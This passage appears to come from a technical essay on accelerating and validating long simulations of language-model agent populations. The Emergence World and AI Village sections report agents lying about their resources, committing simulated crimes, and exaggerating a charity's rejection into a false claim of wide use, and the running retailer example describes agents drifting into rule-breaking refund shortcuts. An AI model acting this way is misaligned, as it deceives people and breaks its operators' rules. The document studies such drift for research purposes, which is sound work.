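Long jumps cause errors even when every measured rate is exact. Suppose the shortcut starts at 5 per cent of agents and spreads at 0.03·y(1 − y) per day. On the first day it gains about 0.14 percentage points, so a jump of 30 days adds 4.3 points and gives 9.3 per cent. But the spread accelerates during those 30 days, so the true share is 11.5 per cent. The next jump then starts from a value that is too low. The table shows the percentage of agents that use the shortcut.

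| Day | True value | Jumps of 30 days | Jumps of 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| 60 | 24 | 17 | 20 |
| 90 | 44 | 29 | 36 |
| 120 | 66 | 48 | 57 |
| 150 | 83 | 71 | 78 |
| 180 | 92 | 89 | 91 |

With 30-day jumps, the result is 15 points too low on day 90 but only 3 points too low on day 180. The shortcut actually reaches half the agents on day 98, while the jumps put this at about day 122. The error shrinks by the end because the spread slows as fewer agents are left to convert, which lets the delayed run catch up. A good match at the end is therefore weak evidence that the timing is right. The schedule of 2 days simulated and 13 skipped does somewhat better than the 30-day jumps, but still gives only 38 per cent on day 90.

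A designer who doesn't know the true values can check the jump length by repeating the calculation with jumps half as long, as Erban and colleagues recommend. In this example, halving the 30-day jumps changes the day-90 result from 29 to 36 per cent, a clear sign that 30 days is too long. The error of such simple jumps is roughly proportional to their length, so adding the difference between the two results to the second one gives a better estimate, about 42 per cent.

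It also helps to choose a coarse variable that changes at a nearly constant rate. As with the competing agent designs earlier, the log-odds rise by a constant amount, here 0.03 a day, so jumping in log-odds gives the right answer whatever the length of the jump. Real habits won't spread this regularly, but jumping in log-odds would probably still reduce the errors.

### What the method has saved

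Tsoumanis and colleagues applied the method to a simulated society of 2,000 agents. Friendships end at a fixed rate, and agents meet new friends at random or through existing ones. The coarse variable was the number of agents in the largest connected group. The researchers simulated 60 steps and skipped 210, which reduced the number of steps they had to simulate by a factor of 4.5.

Rebuilding the network after each jump used up most of that gain. The researchers report a 35 per cent saving in computation, a gain of about 1.5 times. They describe the curves from the two methods as "visually comparable" but give no figure for the error. They also averaged over 2,000 copies of the society, so each burst took 240 million agent-steps. At one model call per agent-step, one burst would cost about nine times as much as the 180-day run of 1,000 language-model agents priced at the start.

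In *On the acceleration of spatially distributed agent-based computations*, Liu, Samaey and colleagues (2014) report a measured error for a simulated market of 3 million traders, each with a mood between −1 (about to sell) and 1 (about to buy). They simulated only a tenth of the time and a fifth of the range of moods, and filled in the rest by interpolation. This took 2 per cent of the work of a full run, but they needed 20 copies to reduce noise, which brought the total to 40 per cent.

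To measure the error, Liu and colleagues replaced the traders with an equation for how many traders have each mood. The typical error was about 0.007 when they divided the range of moods into 11 cells and about 0.0003 with 61 cells, compared with an average density of 0.5. With the actual traders, the results matched the equation "well (although not perfectly)". The researchers think most of the difference arose because the equation is itself an approximation.

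The savings in computation can be far larger. Erban and colleagues simulated 100 million random walkers, a simple model of how bacteria move, and reduced the computation by a factor of at least 1,250. Skipping time contributed a factor of 50, and simulating only the walkers near the borders between cells contributed another factor of 50. Simulating extra copies of the thinly populated cells reduced the combined gain by up to half.

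The walkers were ideal for this because each consisted of only a position and a direction of travel, which a program can recreate with very little computation. The friendship network was harder to rebuild, and the gain fell to 1.5. A language-model agent with months of notes is even harder to rebuild than the network.

### Giving language-model agents a model of the crowd

*Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* also joins a model of the whole population to detailed agents, but it does so to keep long runs from going off course. Its system, M²Sim, simulates every interaction and skips no time.

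An earlier system, MF-LLM, gave each agent a written summary of the public mood, which a language model updated from the agents' latest posts. The 2026 paper proves that this can make any majority keep growing. If agents lean on average 2 percentage points further towards the majority than the summary they read does, and the summary is wrong by at most half a point, the majority is expected to grow by at least 1.5 points at each step once outside news stops. Public opinion therefore rarely reverses.

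M²Sim keeps the written summary and adds explicit numbers, such as the shares of people whose opinion is positive, neutral or negative. At each step it works as follows:

1. A separate neural network predicts the new shares from the earlier ones, the summary, the news and the personalities of the people taking part. It also gives each participant an opinion.
2. A small language model writes each participant's action, based on that person's opinion and personality, the shares, the summary and the news.
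3. Another language model updates the summary from these actions, and the next step begins.

The researchers trained the first network on real sequences of events. They also trained it to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, so that it learned to avoid errors that build up.

They tested the system on discussions from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and on a new collection of cases in which public opinion reversed, drawn from Weibo and the video app Douyin. The table shows how far the simulated mix of actions was from the real one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

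| Test | Language model alone | MF-LLM | M²Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Full-length runs | 1.830 | 1.249 | 0.309 |
| Reversals of opinion | 5.488 | 1.643 | 0.543 |

M²Sim was hardly better than MF-LLM in short runs but far better in long ones, and it remained stable for up to 40,000 interactions, compared with about 300 for MF-LLM. Training on long sequences accounts for much of this advantage. Removing that training from the population network raised the divergence in full-length runs from 0.309 to 0.877 but barely changed it in short runs, so a developer who tested only short runs would have seen no reason to include it.

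The improvement is mostly in the population totals. In full-length runs, M²Sim scored 0.64 on predicting the type of each action, compared with 0.62 for MF-LLM.

The system also relied on real data, starting from the historical shares of opinions and using real actions during a warm-up period. Its population network needs records of many similar events, which Weibo can provide. The retailer may have millions of recorded chats but only one history of how its refund rules wore away. The agents' actions reach the population network only through the written summary, so a new habit that the summary leaves out can't affect the predicted shares.

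### Rebuilding agents that remember

Coarse projective integration has to build a new population after every jump. For the retailer, the program would need 1,000 agents of which, say, 7 per cent use the shortcut. Picking 70 agents is easy, but each also needs a memory, with notes about particular customers, old complaints and the times it used the shortcut. Populations with the same 7 per cent can have very different memories, and may therefore change in different ways.

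The friendship network had a mild form of this problem. Tsoumanis and colleagues built networks with the right largest-group size, numbers of friends and amount of clustering, but when they ran the model, the size of the largest group quickly moved away from the right value and then slowly returned. To fix this, they ran each new network for about 70 steps, added or removed members until the largest group was the right size again, and repeated this two or three times.

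Sieber, Marschler and Starke (2017), in *Convergence of equation-free methods in the case of finite time scale separation*, found a more general way to cancel such errors. Let P(t; y) be the value a researcher measures after building a population with coarse value y and running it for time t. To find the value y_new that follows y_old after a time δ, they solve

P(h; y_new) = P(h + δ; y_old)

where h is the healing time. Both sides contain a freshly built population, so both contain the same kind of building error.

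Suppose the shortcut appears too often in the invented memories, so that every new population gains 2 extra percentage points while it heals. A population built at 10 per cent shows 12 per cent after healing and 12.6 per cent two days later. A population built at 10.6 per cent would show 12.6 per cent after healing, so the real change in two days is 0.6 points. Without this correction, every cycle would add the extra 2 points to the result, or about 24 points over the 12 cycles of a 180-day run.

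Sieber and colleagues proved that the error of their method vanishes as the healing time grows, provided the fast variables settle faster than the slow ones move. The difference in speed doesn't have to be large, and in one of their examples the ratio was only 2. But the proof covers only systems without randomness. The theory is weaker for random systems, which include all simulations with language models.

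Healing only removes errors that fade. An invented note can still affect an agent months later, so a few days of healing won't remove its influence. Memory is itself one of the slow processes, and a handful of averages can't describe it.

This problem has partial remedies. Agents with short memories soon forget everything the program invented. In the Chicago simulation, an agent remembered only its last eight steps by default. For agents with long memories, the designer can save the real memory files at the end of each burst. To move from 5 to 7 per cent, the program could then give 20 agents copies of the memories of agents that already use the shortcut. The copied memories would be genuine, but they would be duplicates and would lack 13 days of experience. Replaying recorded chats could fill that gap but would also reduce the gain.

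### When slow variables act quickly

Averaging also assumes that nothing abrupt happens during a jump, but a slowly changing share can trigger an abrupt change when it reaches a threshold. Suppose managers ban the shortcut as soon as 20 per cent of agents use it, and the ban changes every agent's behaviour within a day. In the example above, the share reaches 20 per cent on day 52. With 30-day jumps, the simulated share is 17 per cent on day 60 and 29 per cent on day 90, so the simulated managers act 38 days late.

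The obvious fix is to take shorter jumps when something is about to happen. *Generalised projective integration scheme in equation-free multiscale modelling* (Karmakar and Dalal, 2026) presents a scheme that can change the lengths of its bursts and jumps during a run. It measures the separation at each moment as the ratio of the fastest rate of change in the system to the slowest. The scheme did better than existing ones on three test problems, but all three were equations, from which these rates can be calculated directly. With AI agents, a designer would have to estimate the rates from experiments and know about the 20 per cent rule in advance to shorten the jumps in time.

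Some slow change also happens in rare, sudden steps. In *Equation-free modeling of evolving diseases*, Cisternas, Gear and colleagues simulated a virus that mutates as it spreads among about 10,000 people. At a high mutation rate, the virus changed smoothly. The details of the population settled in about 0.01 years and the coarse variables changed over about 0.1 years, so simulation bursts of 0.05 years were long enough, with 250 copies of the simulation to reduce noise.

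When the researchers lowered the mutation rate by a factor of 10,000, almost nothing happened for long periods, until a single mutation started a new wave of infections. A burst run during a quiet period would measure a rate of zero, so every jump would predict more quiet. The retailer would have the same problem with a trick that one agent discovers once in eight months and all the others copy within a week. The retailer could do better by planting the trick deliberately, simulating the following week in full, and separately estimating how often agents make such discoveries.

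### Near a tipping point

A tipping point is a value of a slow variable at which a small further change sends the system into a very different state. Close to it, the fast part takes longer and longer to settle. The simplest equation with this property is

dx/dt = x² − d

where d is a slow variable that measures the distance to the tipping point. As long as d is positive, x can rest at −√d, and small disturbances fade at the rate 2√d. If d falls from 1 to 0.01, they take ten times as long to fade. Once d is below zero, x has no resting point and runs away.

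For the retailer, x could be the share of staff who sign refunds without reading them, and d could shrink as the number of refunds grows. Staff who normally settle into a new routine within 2 days might need 20 days near the tipping point. A 2-day burst would then end before they had settled, and an estimate of the slow trend based on it would reflect the unfinished adjustment instead.

*Tasks Makyth Models* (Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues, 2023) studies a tipping point in a simulated market of 50,000 traders, the same type of market that Liu and colleagues used. A number g sets how strongly the traders imitate one another. When g is above about 45.5, they all rush to buy and create a bubble. Because trading is random, a bubble can also start when g is slightly lower. An equation derived by hand for infinitely many traders puts the tipping point too low, so even a good equation for the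 averages can be wrong near a tipping point, where accuracy matters most.

Short bursts are still useful here for finding the tipping point rather than jumping across it. For some settings, the friendship network can settle into either a dense or a sparse state. A balance point lies between the two, but an ordinary simulation never stays there because the network moves towards one state or the other. Tsoumanis and colleagues found this point by searching for a population whose coarse variable was the same after 60 steps as before. The retailer could use the same search to find the share of careless staff above which carelessness spreads and below which it dies out.

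### Learning an equation from short runs

Another option is to learn an equation from the short simulations and then run that equation, called a surrogate model, in place of the full simulation. *Learning differential equation models from stochastic agent-based model simulations* (Nardini and Baker, 2020) shows that this can work with few simulations, and that the learned equations make accurate predictions in some cases where equations derived from the agents' rules fail.

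For the shortcut, a designer could run 2-day bursts from ten shares between 5 and 95 per cent, which takes 20 simulated days, not counting copies. Plotting the measured rate against the share would give a curve close to 0.03·y(1 − y). A computer can use that curve to calculate the share over 180 days in one-hour steps with almost no computing time, which removes the timing error of the long jumps. The designer can also try other starting values without running new simulations.

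The curve would apply only to the conditions under which the designer measured it. If the queue were long 50 per cent of the time instead of 30, the shortcut would spread faster. *Enhancing generalizability of model discovery across parameter space with multi-experiment equation learning* (2025) addresses this problem for models of growing cell populations by learning from simulations at many settings and relating those settings to the terms of the equation. The learned models generally did better than a standard averaged equation when neighbouring cells strongly influenced one another, so the method may also suit agents that copy their neighbours.

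Fabiani and colleagues argue that the choice of surrogate model should depend on the task. To locate the tipping point, they trained a detailed equation for the distribution of the traders' moods. To estimate how long a bubble would take to form, they used a much simpler stochastic equation that is valid only near the tipping point. The detailed equation needed far more data, which was hard to collect because the market can run away quickly.

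A surrogate doesn't solve the problem of memory. If agents with old notes spread the shortcut differently from agents with new ones, a surrogate based only on the share of agents using the shortcut will be wrong, however carefully the designer fits it. The surrogate also leaves out any behaviour that never occurred in the short runs.

### Testing whether the timescales separate

A designer can check these assumptions before spending money on a long run. *Modeling disease transmission near eradication* calls the choice of coarse variables critical. Holiday and Kevrekidis (2016), in *Equation-free analysis of a dynamically evolving multigraph*, show how to test that choice. They modeled a network whose links keep moving, and used the list of how many links each member has as their coarse variable. They then built networks with the same list but very different numbers of triangles (groups of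 three members all linked to each other). If the list is enough to describe the network, these differences should soon disappear.

The time the fast process takes grows with the square of the number of members, while the time the slow change takes grows with the cube. For a network of 100 members, this suggests that the slow change takes roughly a hundred times as long.

A similar test for the retailer's agents would have five steps:

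1. Build three populations of 1,000 agents in which 20 per cent use the shortcut. In one, spread the users evenly across all teams. In another, put them all in two teams. In the third, spread them evenly but make their notes about the shortcut six months old instead of a week old.
2. Run several copies of each population for ten days with the same customers.
3. Every day, record the share of users and a few other statistics, such as the refund rate and the number of agents that have a user in their team.
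4. Find out how long the differences between the populations take to shrink to 37 per cent of their original size. This is the fast time.
5. Measure how quickly the share itself grows, and compare the two times.

Suppose the gap in refund rates between the evenly spread population and the one with two teams shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3.7 in two days, so the fast time is 2 days. If the shortcut spreads at 0.03·y(1 − y), the slow time is about 1/0.03, or 33 days. The ratio is about 17, better than the factor of 10 in the virus model.

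A burst of 2 days would still be too short, because more than a third of the building error would remain at the end. After 6 days only about 5 per cent would remain. With 6 days of healing, 2 days of measurement and 13 days skipped, the gain is 21/8, or about 2.6, instead of 7.5.

If the shortcut still spreads more slowly after ten days in the population with old notes, even though the share of users is the same, that share alone doesn't determine what happens next. The designer can add the average age of the notes as another coarse variable and repeat the test. If differences remain after two or three such additions, the population probably can't be summarised well enough for jumps, and simulating or replaying the whole period would be safer.

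The test should also be repeated with different percentages of agents using the shortcut, because agents that settle in two days at 5 per cent may take much longer near a tipping point.

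## Checking accelerated results against long runs

An accelerated experiment can pass every test described so far and still wrongly predict how agents will behave in month six. The direct way to check is to run a population of agents for six months and compare the results. Few researchers have done this, because long runs are expensive and the models change in the meantime. But some long runs exist, and medicine and online advertising have developed methods for dealing with similar waits for long-term outcomes.

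### Fixing a forecast and scoring it

Suppose 3 per cent of the retailer's refunds break the rules today, and an accelerated run predicts 5 per cent in six months. The retailer could check the prediction in five steps:

1. Before the long run starts, write down the forecast, its date and exactly how to measure the result. Nobody can score "refund behaviour will get worse".
2. Write down what a simple rule predicts. The usual choice is "no change", which here means 3 per cent.
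3. Start the long run under the same conditions as the short one, and don't adjust it. If managers see the forecast and tighten their audits, it may fail because they acted on it.
4. Measure the result at several dates, since a forecast with the wrong timing can still match at the end, as happened with the long jumps in the previous section. Use the same test questions each time, as in the memory-snapshot experiments, so that harder customers don't look like worse agents.
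5. Compare the two errors:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the simple rule)

If the true figure is 4.2 per cent, the forecast is off by 0.8 percentage points and the simple rule by 1.2, so the skill is 0.33. If it is 3.5 per cent, the errors are 1.5 and 0.5 and the skill is −2, which means the retailer would have done better to use the simple rule.

A forecast of no change can be hard to beat. The panel of simulated manufacturers described earlier was barely more accurate than that. If the quantity is already moving, a fairer baseline is a forecast that the recent trend will continue, though this can also be badly wrong, as it was when extrapolated from the first generation of the owl lineages.

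One good forecast is weak evidence that a method works, because a worthless method would still beat an equally worthless rule half the time. It would win at least eight of ten independent comparisons only about 5 per cent of the time. Ten measurements on one fleet aren't independent, so the retailer would need several fleets or several periods.

The long run can also be a simulation, which is safer than experimenting on real customers. But if both runs use the same simulated customers, agreement shows only that the acceleration did not distort the results, because the customers could be equally unrealistic in both.

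### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four of the towns, a single model controlled every agent: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. All five towns had the same roles, rules, starting resources and tools.

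The agents' energy fell constantly, they died if it reached zero, and recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by convincing the others that its recent work deserved a grant. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the program gave the agents a tool for committing each. Agents could also propose new rules, which needed 70 per cent approval.

The table combines figures from the paper and from the company's post about the study. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. Confirmed lies are false statements that the researchers checked against the program's records.

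| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |

All the Grok agents were dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they didn't do what they needed to survive and died within seven days. All ten Gemini agents survived in the town with the most crime of the five, so the crime count was a poor predictor of survival.

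It was also a poor guide to honesty. Claude agents told their neighbours that they had no credits and would shut down, when the ledger showed they still had unspent credits. The count of 18 overstates how often this happened, because a lie sent to five agents counts five times. It also excludes 11 false statements agents made during declared experiments on one another.

The towns made rules in very different ways. The Claude agents passed about a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction, and went on to cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. With so little dissent, it is hard to tell whether they weighed the proposals. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted. Agents in the mixed town voted most often and had the lowest rate of agreement.

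In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown by agent, though the post by Akkil and colleagues gives a total of 352 for the same town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. For Claude agents, the share rose from zero to 0.04 per cent. Kade, a Claude agent, threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library, twice each. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it.

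That is plausible, but the agents' roles differ between the two towns, as well as the models they live with. The conflict mediator's instructions recommend "physical confrontations". A Grok agent had this role in the Grok town and took part in that town's first fight, while a Gemini agent had it in the mixed town. Comparing only the three roles that Grok played in both towns would remove this difference. The Claude result is based on three acts by one agent.

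The crime figures partly measure how each model handles contradictory instructions, so they also shouldn't be read as ordinary rates. The prompt applied stress, in the sense used earlier, by telling agents they could gain influence by punching others and then adding that violence was a crime.

The paper describes the 15 days as real time in one place and simulated time in another. The town's clock followed New York's and its agents received live news, which suggests real time. Even so, the amount an agent experienced in 15 days varied between towns. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed one, so it had more than twice as many to record in memory.

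The study retrained no models and added no agents, although the mixed town approved a new resident. Its results can therefore inform forecasts about memory, social influence and rule-making, but they can't be used to check results from accelerated retraining or selection.

### What the first week revealed

Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had visibly diverged within a week and that their final outcomes were essentially settled by then. They conclude that predicting long runs from early data is a realistic goal. If they are right, an operator could watch a new fleet for a week and stop it if the early data predicted a bad outcome.

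But everyone in two of the five towns, Grok and GPT-5-mini, was dead by the end of the week, so telling those towns apart from the others took no forecasting. A forecast of "no change" would have been right about survival in the Claude and Gemini towns, but probably wrong about the mixed town, where the deaths seem to have come around 8 April, the eleventh day.

The paper's daily counts, which cover 17 calendar dates, allow a stricter test. They come from a language model that flagged possible violations, including attempts and mere mentions, and nobody checked most of the flags. The table shows two forecasts that use only the first seven dates. One continues the average for that week, and the other continues the last day's count.

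| Town | Flags after 7 dates | Forecast from the week's average | Forecast from the last day | Actual flags after 17 dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 249 | 605 | 789 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 127 | 308 | 447 | 600 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

Both forecasts get the order right, which supports the weaker claim that early data can separate a violent town from a peaceful one. But their totals are much too low. The weekly average falls 41 per cent short of the Gemini total and 49 per cent short of the mixed one, and the last-day rule falls about a quarter short of each. Nothing in the first week indicated that the mixed town would receive 162 flags on 8 April or only three over the last two days. The deaths of seven of its ten agents are a simpler explanation for crime levelling off there than the paper's suggestions that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents had learned restraint.

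The outcome labels are also too loose to score. The researchers assigned them after the runs. Their written definition counts a town as collapsed if fewer than half of its original agents are still operational before the end. Three towns meet that definition, but the researchers labelled only the Grok town a collapse. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", a category that requires an intact population.

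These figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found the same broad outcome each time, with different numbers. This consistency is encouraging, but if a Grok town collapses every time, anyone who knows which model the agents use can predict the collapse on day zero. An early warning based on a week of observation has to improve on that prediction. Researchers could test whether it does by developing a forecasting rule on some of the repeated runs and scoring it on the others.

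Runs that are broadly consistent can still differ a lot in their details. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 runs of 30 hours began under identical conditions, but the agents took up different activities at different times. An experimenter who ran only one could have mistaken its particular course for an effect of the set-up.

### A social network after eight months

Data from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, allow a direct comparison between a short window and a long one. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) first analysed the site's opening 12 days, with 369,209 posts by about 46,000 active agents, and warned that the patterns might be temporary. They kept collecting data until 6 October, when they had 4.2 million posts by 184,909 agents, and repeated the analysis.

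Several patterns lasted. Upvotes grew more slowly than discussions did, in proportion to

(number of comments)^0.78

in the first 12 days and with an exponent of 0.79 over the longer period. A discussion with ten times as many comments therefore got only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit, where people vote, it gets about ten times as many. New comments also kept arriving at a rate roughly proportional to 1 divided by the age of the post.

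Other patterns disappeared. At first, the number of comments per post followed a power law, in which extremely long discussions are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Over eight months, a lognormal curve, whose tail eventually falls off faster, fitted better. The depth of discussions clustered around one typical value at first and around two values later.

A simulation built to match the launch period would have reproduced some of its features for the wrong reason. Nothing in the first 12 days showed which patterns would last. Part of the change could be due to incomplete data, since the researchers collected only about 85 per cent of new posts from June onwards, but a gap of that size is unlikely to explain a second cluster.

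### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and the agents share a group chat. They usually get a new goal each week, such as organising an event or building a website. About every 40 actions, an agent chooses what to save in its notes, and it shortens them when they get too long. The notes carry over from one goal to the next. The village costs around 10,000 dollars a month, so a long run is affordable if it is small.

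According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the village began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents working eight. That is an increase from 8 agent-hours a day to 216. A month in the village now contains about 27 times as much activity as it did at the start, so "after a year" is a misleading measure of how much the agents have been through.

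The village has produced slow failures that a short test would probably miss. In one project, the agents offered charities a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite, possibly automatic, rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that claim to memory to mention in later messages. By the end they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million potential recipients. This is the same kind of drift as in the invented "mild spicy food" example from the section on memory, but it happened in a working system.

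The village can't show what caused such a failure, because there is no second village to compare it with. The village's membership, working hours and goals all change, and until August 2025 anyone watching could also write in the agents' chat.

In spring 2025 the agents raised 1,984 dollars for charity. A year later, much more capable agents given the same goal worked for a similar number of hours and raised 510 dollars. A forecast of no change would have been almost four times too high, and a forecast based on the models' abilities would have been worse. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to the audience. Viewers had given most of the money in 2025. By 2026 they could no longer take part, and an AI fundraiser had lost some of the novelty that, as Tekofsky points out, only the first one could have.

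AI Digest now offers the transcripts to researchers, who could use them for forecasting tests, for instance by giving a forecaster the first two weeks of a goal and scoring its predictions for the third. This would show whether early signs of trouble predict what happens later, though it wouldn't replace a controlled comparison.

### A public economy with human owners

AIvilization is a larger online society, with tens of thousands of agents that work, study, manufacture goods and trade. It opened to the public in late August 2025. In *AIvilization v0*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 555,402 price records from 23 markets. The price of fish stayed between 304.4 and 304.8 coins during one week of September, and rose by only 1 per cent over the whole period of the records. A forecast of no change would have been very accurate for fish but badly wrong for apples, whose price rose 184-fold.

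Users can steer these agents by setting their long-term goals, giving them direct orders or chatting with them, and all three can affect what the agents remember. Agents that received more steering changed their self-descriptions more. The steering may have caused this, but users may also pay more attention to agents that are already changing. In either case, months of stable operation don't show that the agents would have remained stable without steering.

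Fan and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with 80 agents in each condition and the game running 35 times faster than normal. In one task, agents had to produce advanced goods while looking after their health. Those with the full planning system reached an average education score of 20.9, compared with 6.4 for agents whose plans couldn't branch into parallel goals. The researchers sped up all the game's timed processes by the same factor, which preserves their relative timing. But this doesn't shorten a language model's response time. If the clock runs while a model takes ten seconds to answer, almost six minutes pass in the game, and prices may move in the meantime.

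The public run doesn't test these accelerated results, because Fan and colleagues use the two kinds of evidence for different questions. They could connect the two by running the same 80 agents at normal speed and checking whether the difference in education is the same.

### Short-term measures that stand in for long-term ones

A medical trial may need years to show whether a drug prevents deaths, so researchers often use a short-term measure instead, such as blood pressure after a few weeks. This is called a surrogate outcome. The retailer could similarly use the number of bad notes in an agent's memory after 30 days as a surrogate for wrongful refunds in month six.

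A correlation between accelerated and long-run results isn't enough to show that accelerated runs can replace long ones. Irregular heartbeats were a known warning sign in heart-attack patients, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, tested drugs meant to suppress them. Two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more patients died on those drugs than on a placebo.

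In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the long-term outcome. S has to predict Y, and for anyone who already knows S, learning T must add nothing:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

This is the Prentice criterion. It means that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate.

Suppose the retailer's past records show that

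wrongful refunds per 1,000 chats in month six = 2 + 0.1 · (bad notes on day 30)

The retailer tests a program that summarises memories more aggressively. After 30 days the agents have 60 bad notes instead of 100, so the formula predicts that wrongful refunds will fall from 12 to 8. But the program also removes reminders of the refund limit, which adds 6 wrongful refunds regardless of the number of bad notes. The true figure is 8 + 6 = 14, so wrongful refunds rise even though the surrogate, the number of bad notes, improves.

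Neither the 30-day test nor the old records could have revealed this, because the test ended before month six and the old records came from agents that didn't use the program. The retailer could have found the second path only by thinking of it in advance or by running the program for six months.

Using several surrogates at once makes such a gap less likely. *The Surrogate Index* (Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, 2019) describes a way to combine them. Researchers use older data containing both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from all the measures. They then apply the formula to everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average for the control group.

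Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California for which nine years of results already existed. Using employment data from only the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. Their test was forecast-and-score checking done in retrospect, and it is a good precedent for anyone with old deployment records.

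The method assumes that the surrogates together capture the treatment's whole effect, and that the old formula still holds in the new experiment. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents. In the example, the retailer could add the share of prompts that lack the refund limit as a second surrogate. But if that share had always been close to 10 per cent, the old records would contain almost no information about what happens when it reaches 70 per cent. A new model might also react differently to the same bad notes, which would make the old formula wrong even if the retailer had measured everything that mattered.

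Online companies have another way to find slow effects. Showing more advertisements earns more money immediately, but people may gradually learn to ignore them. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google measured this learning in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). They showed two groups of users different advertisements for a long period, then showed both the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks came from what the users had learned. The researchers used such results to predict long-term effects from short-term measures, and Google halved the amount of advertising on its mobile search pages.

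The retailer could copy this design by running half its agents under a strict refund policy and half under a generous one for three months, then putting them all under the same policy with the same kinds of customers. Any remaining difference between the two groups would show what the agents' memories had carried over. Hohnhold and colleagues also compared, on the same day, users who had seen a treatment for a long time with users who were new to it, which removes the effect of the season. This is especially easy with agents, since the retailer can create a copy with an empty memory at any time, including during the Christmas rush.

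### When the model changes during the test

A six-month run begun with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would end in December, after Anthropic had replaced that model with a newer version. The run would have had trouble much earlier, because the US government took Fable 5 offline after only a few days, according to Towards AI's *TAI #209*. *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, cost about 25 per cent less for typical work. This gave most operators a reason to switch even if they were satisfied with the old version.

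Agent turnover in the AI Village was fast. Three of its four original agents had left by 24 April 2025, in its fourth week, according to AI Digest. One later arrival, o4-mini, stayed for a day. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 19 models in nine months.

The simplest solution is to freeze the model for the full six months, so that an upgrade can't explain the result. This requires the developer to keep the old version available. Village agents leave when companies shut down their models, and Akkil and colleagues warn that the same problem could prevent others from repeating their study. A model with public weights avoids this, since the experimenter can keep a copy. In either case, the finished study describes a model that many operators no longer use. That is a serious problem if the retailer wants to know what its current fleet will do next year, but it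 matters little when testing whether an acceleration method works, because the short and long runs can use the same old model.

Experimenters can also swap models on a schedule, as a real operator would. If every agent switches on the same day, they can't separate the new model's effects from those of other events that week. If half the teams switch in month two and the rest in month four, both versions serve the same customers for two months.

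A swap also gives the new model the old model's notes, and the experiment should test their effect separately. Suppose the old model breaks refund rules in 5 per cent of test cases with six months of notes and in 3 per cent with an empty memory, while the new model breaks them in 4 per cent with the same notes and in 1 per cent with an empty memory. The notes add two percentage points to the old model's rate and three to the new model's. If the retailer tested both models only with the notes, it would see the rate fall by one point and wrongly conclude that the new model handles old notes better. The drawback of scheduled swaps is the number of groups, since each new version needs its own comparison.

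The third reply is to look for properties that many models share and make claims only about those. The leak experiment described earlier did this on a small scale, with seven combinations of model and platform. Moltbook is a more natural case. Its agents belonged to many people, who could change them at any time, yet the relation between upvotes and comments hardly changed in eight months. De Marzo and Garcia tested four explanations for it, including downvotes and the popularity of authors, and ruled out all four. The cause is still unknown, so we can't predict which change would end the relation.

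Properties shared across models may also be scarce. In Emergence World, survival, crime and rule-making all depended heavily on the model. Even a property found in four out of four models could be missing from a fifth. If the fifth were a random draw from the same pool, a standard estimate would give it a 5 in 6 chance of having the property. But a new generation of models isn't a random draw from the old one, so that estimate may not apply.

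Freezing the model is the best choice for checking an acceleration method. To forecast a fleet that will be upgraded, the retailer needs scheduled model swaps, and it could keep one small team on a frozen model throughout. If the frozen team drifts as much as the others, the cause is probably in the memories, the rules or the customers. If only the upgraded teams drift, the upgrades are the first thing to check.
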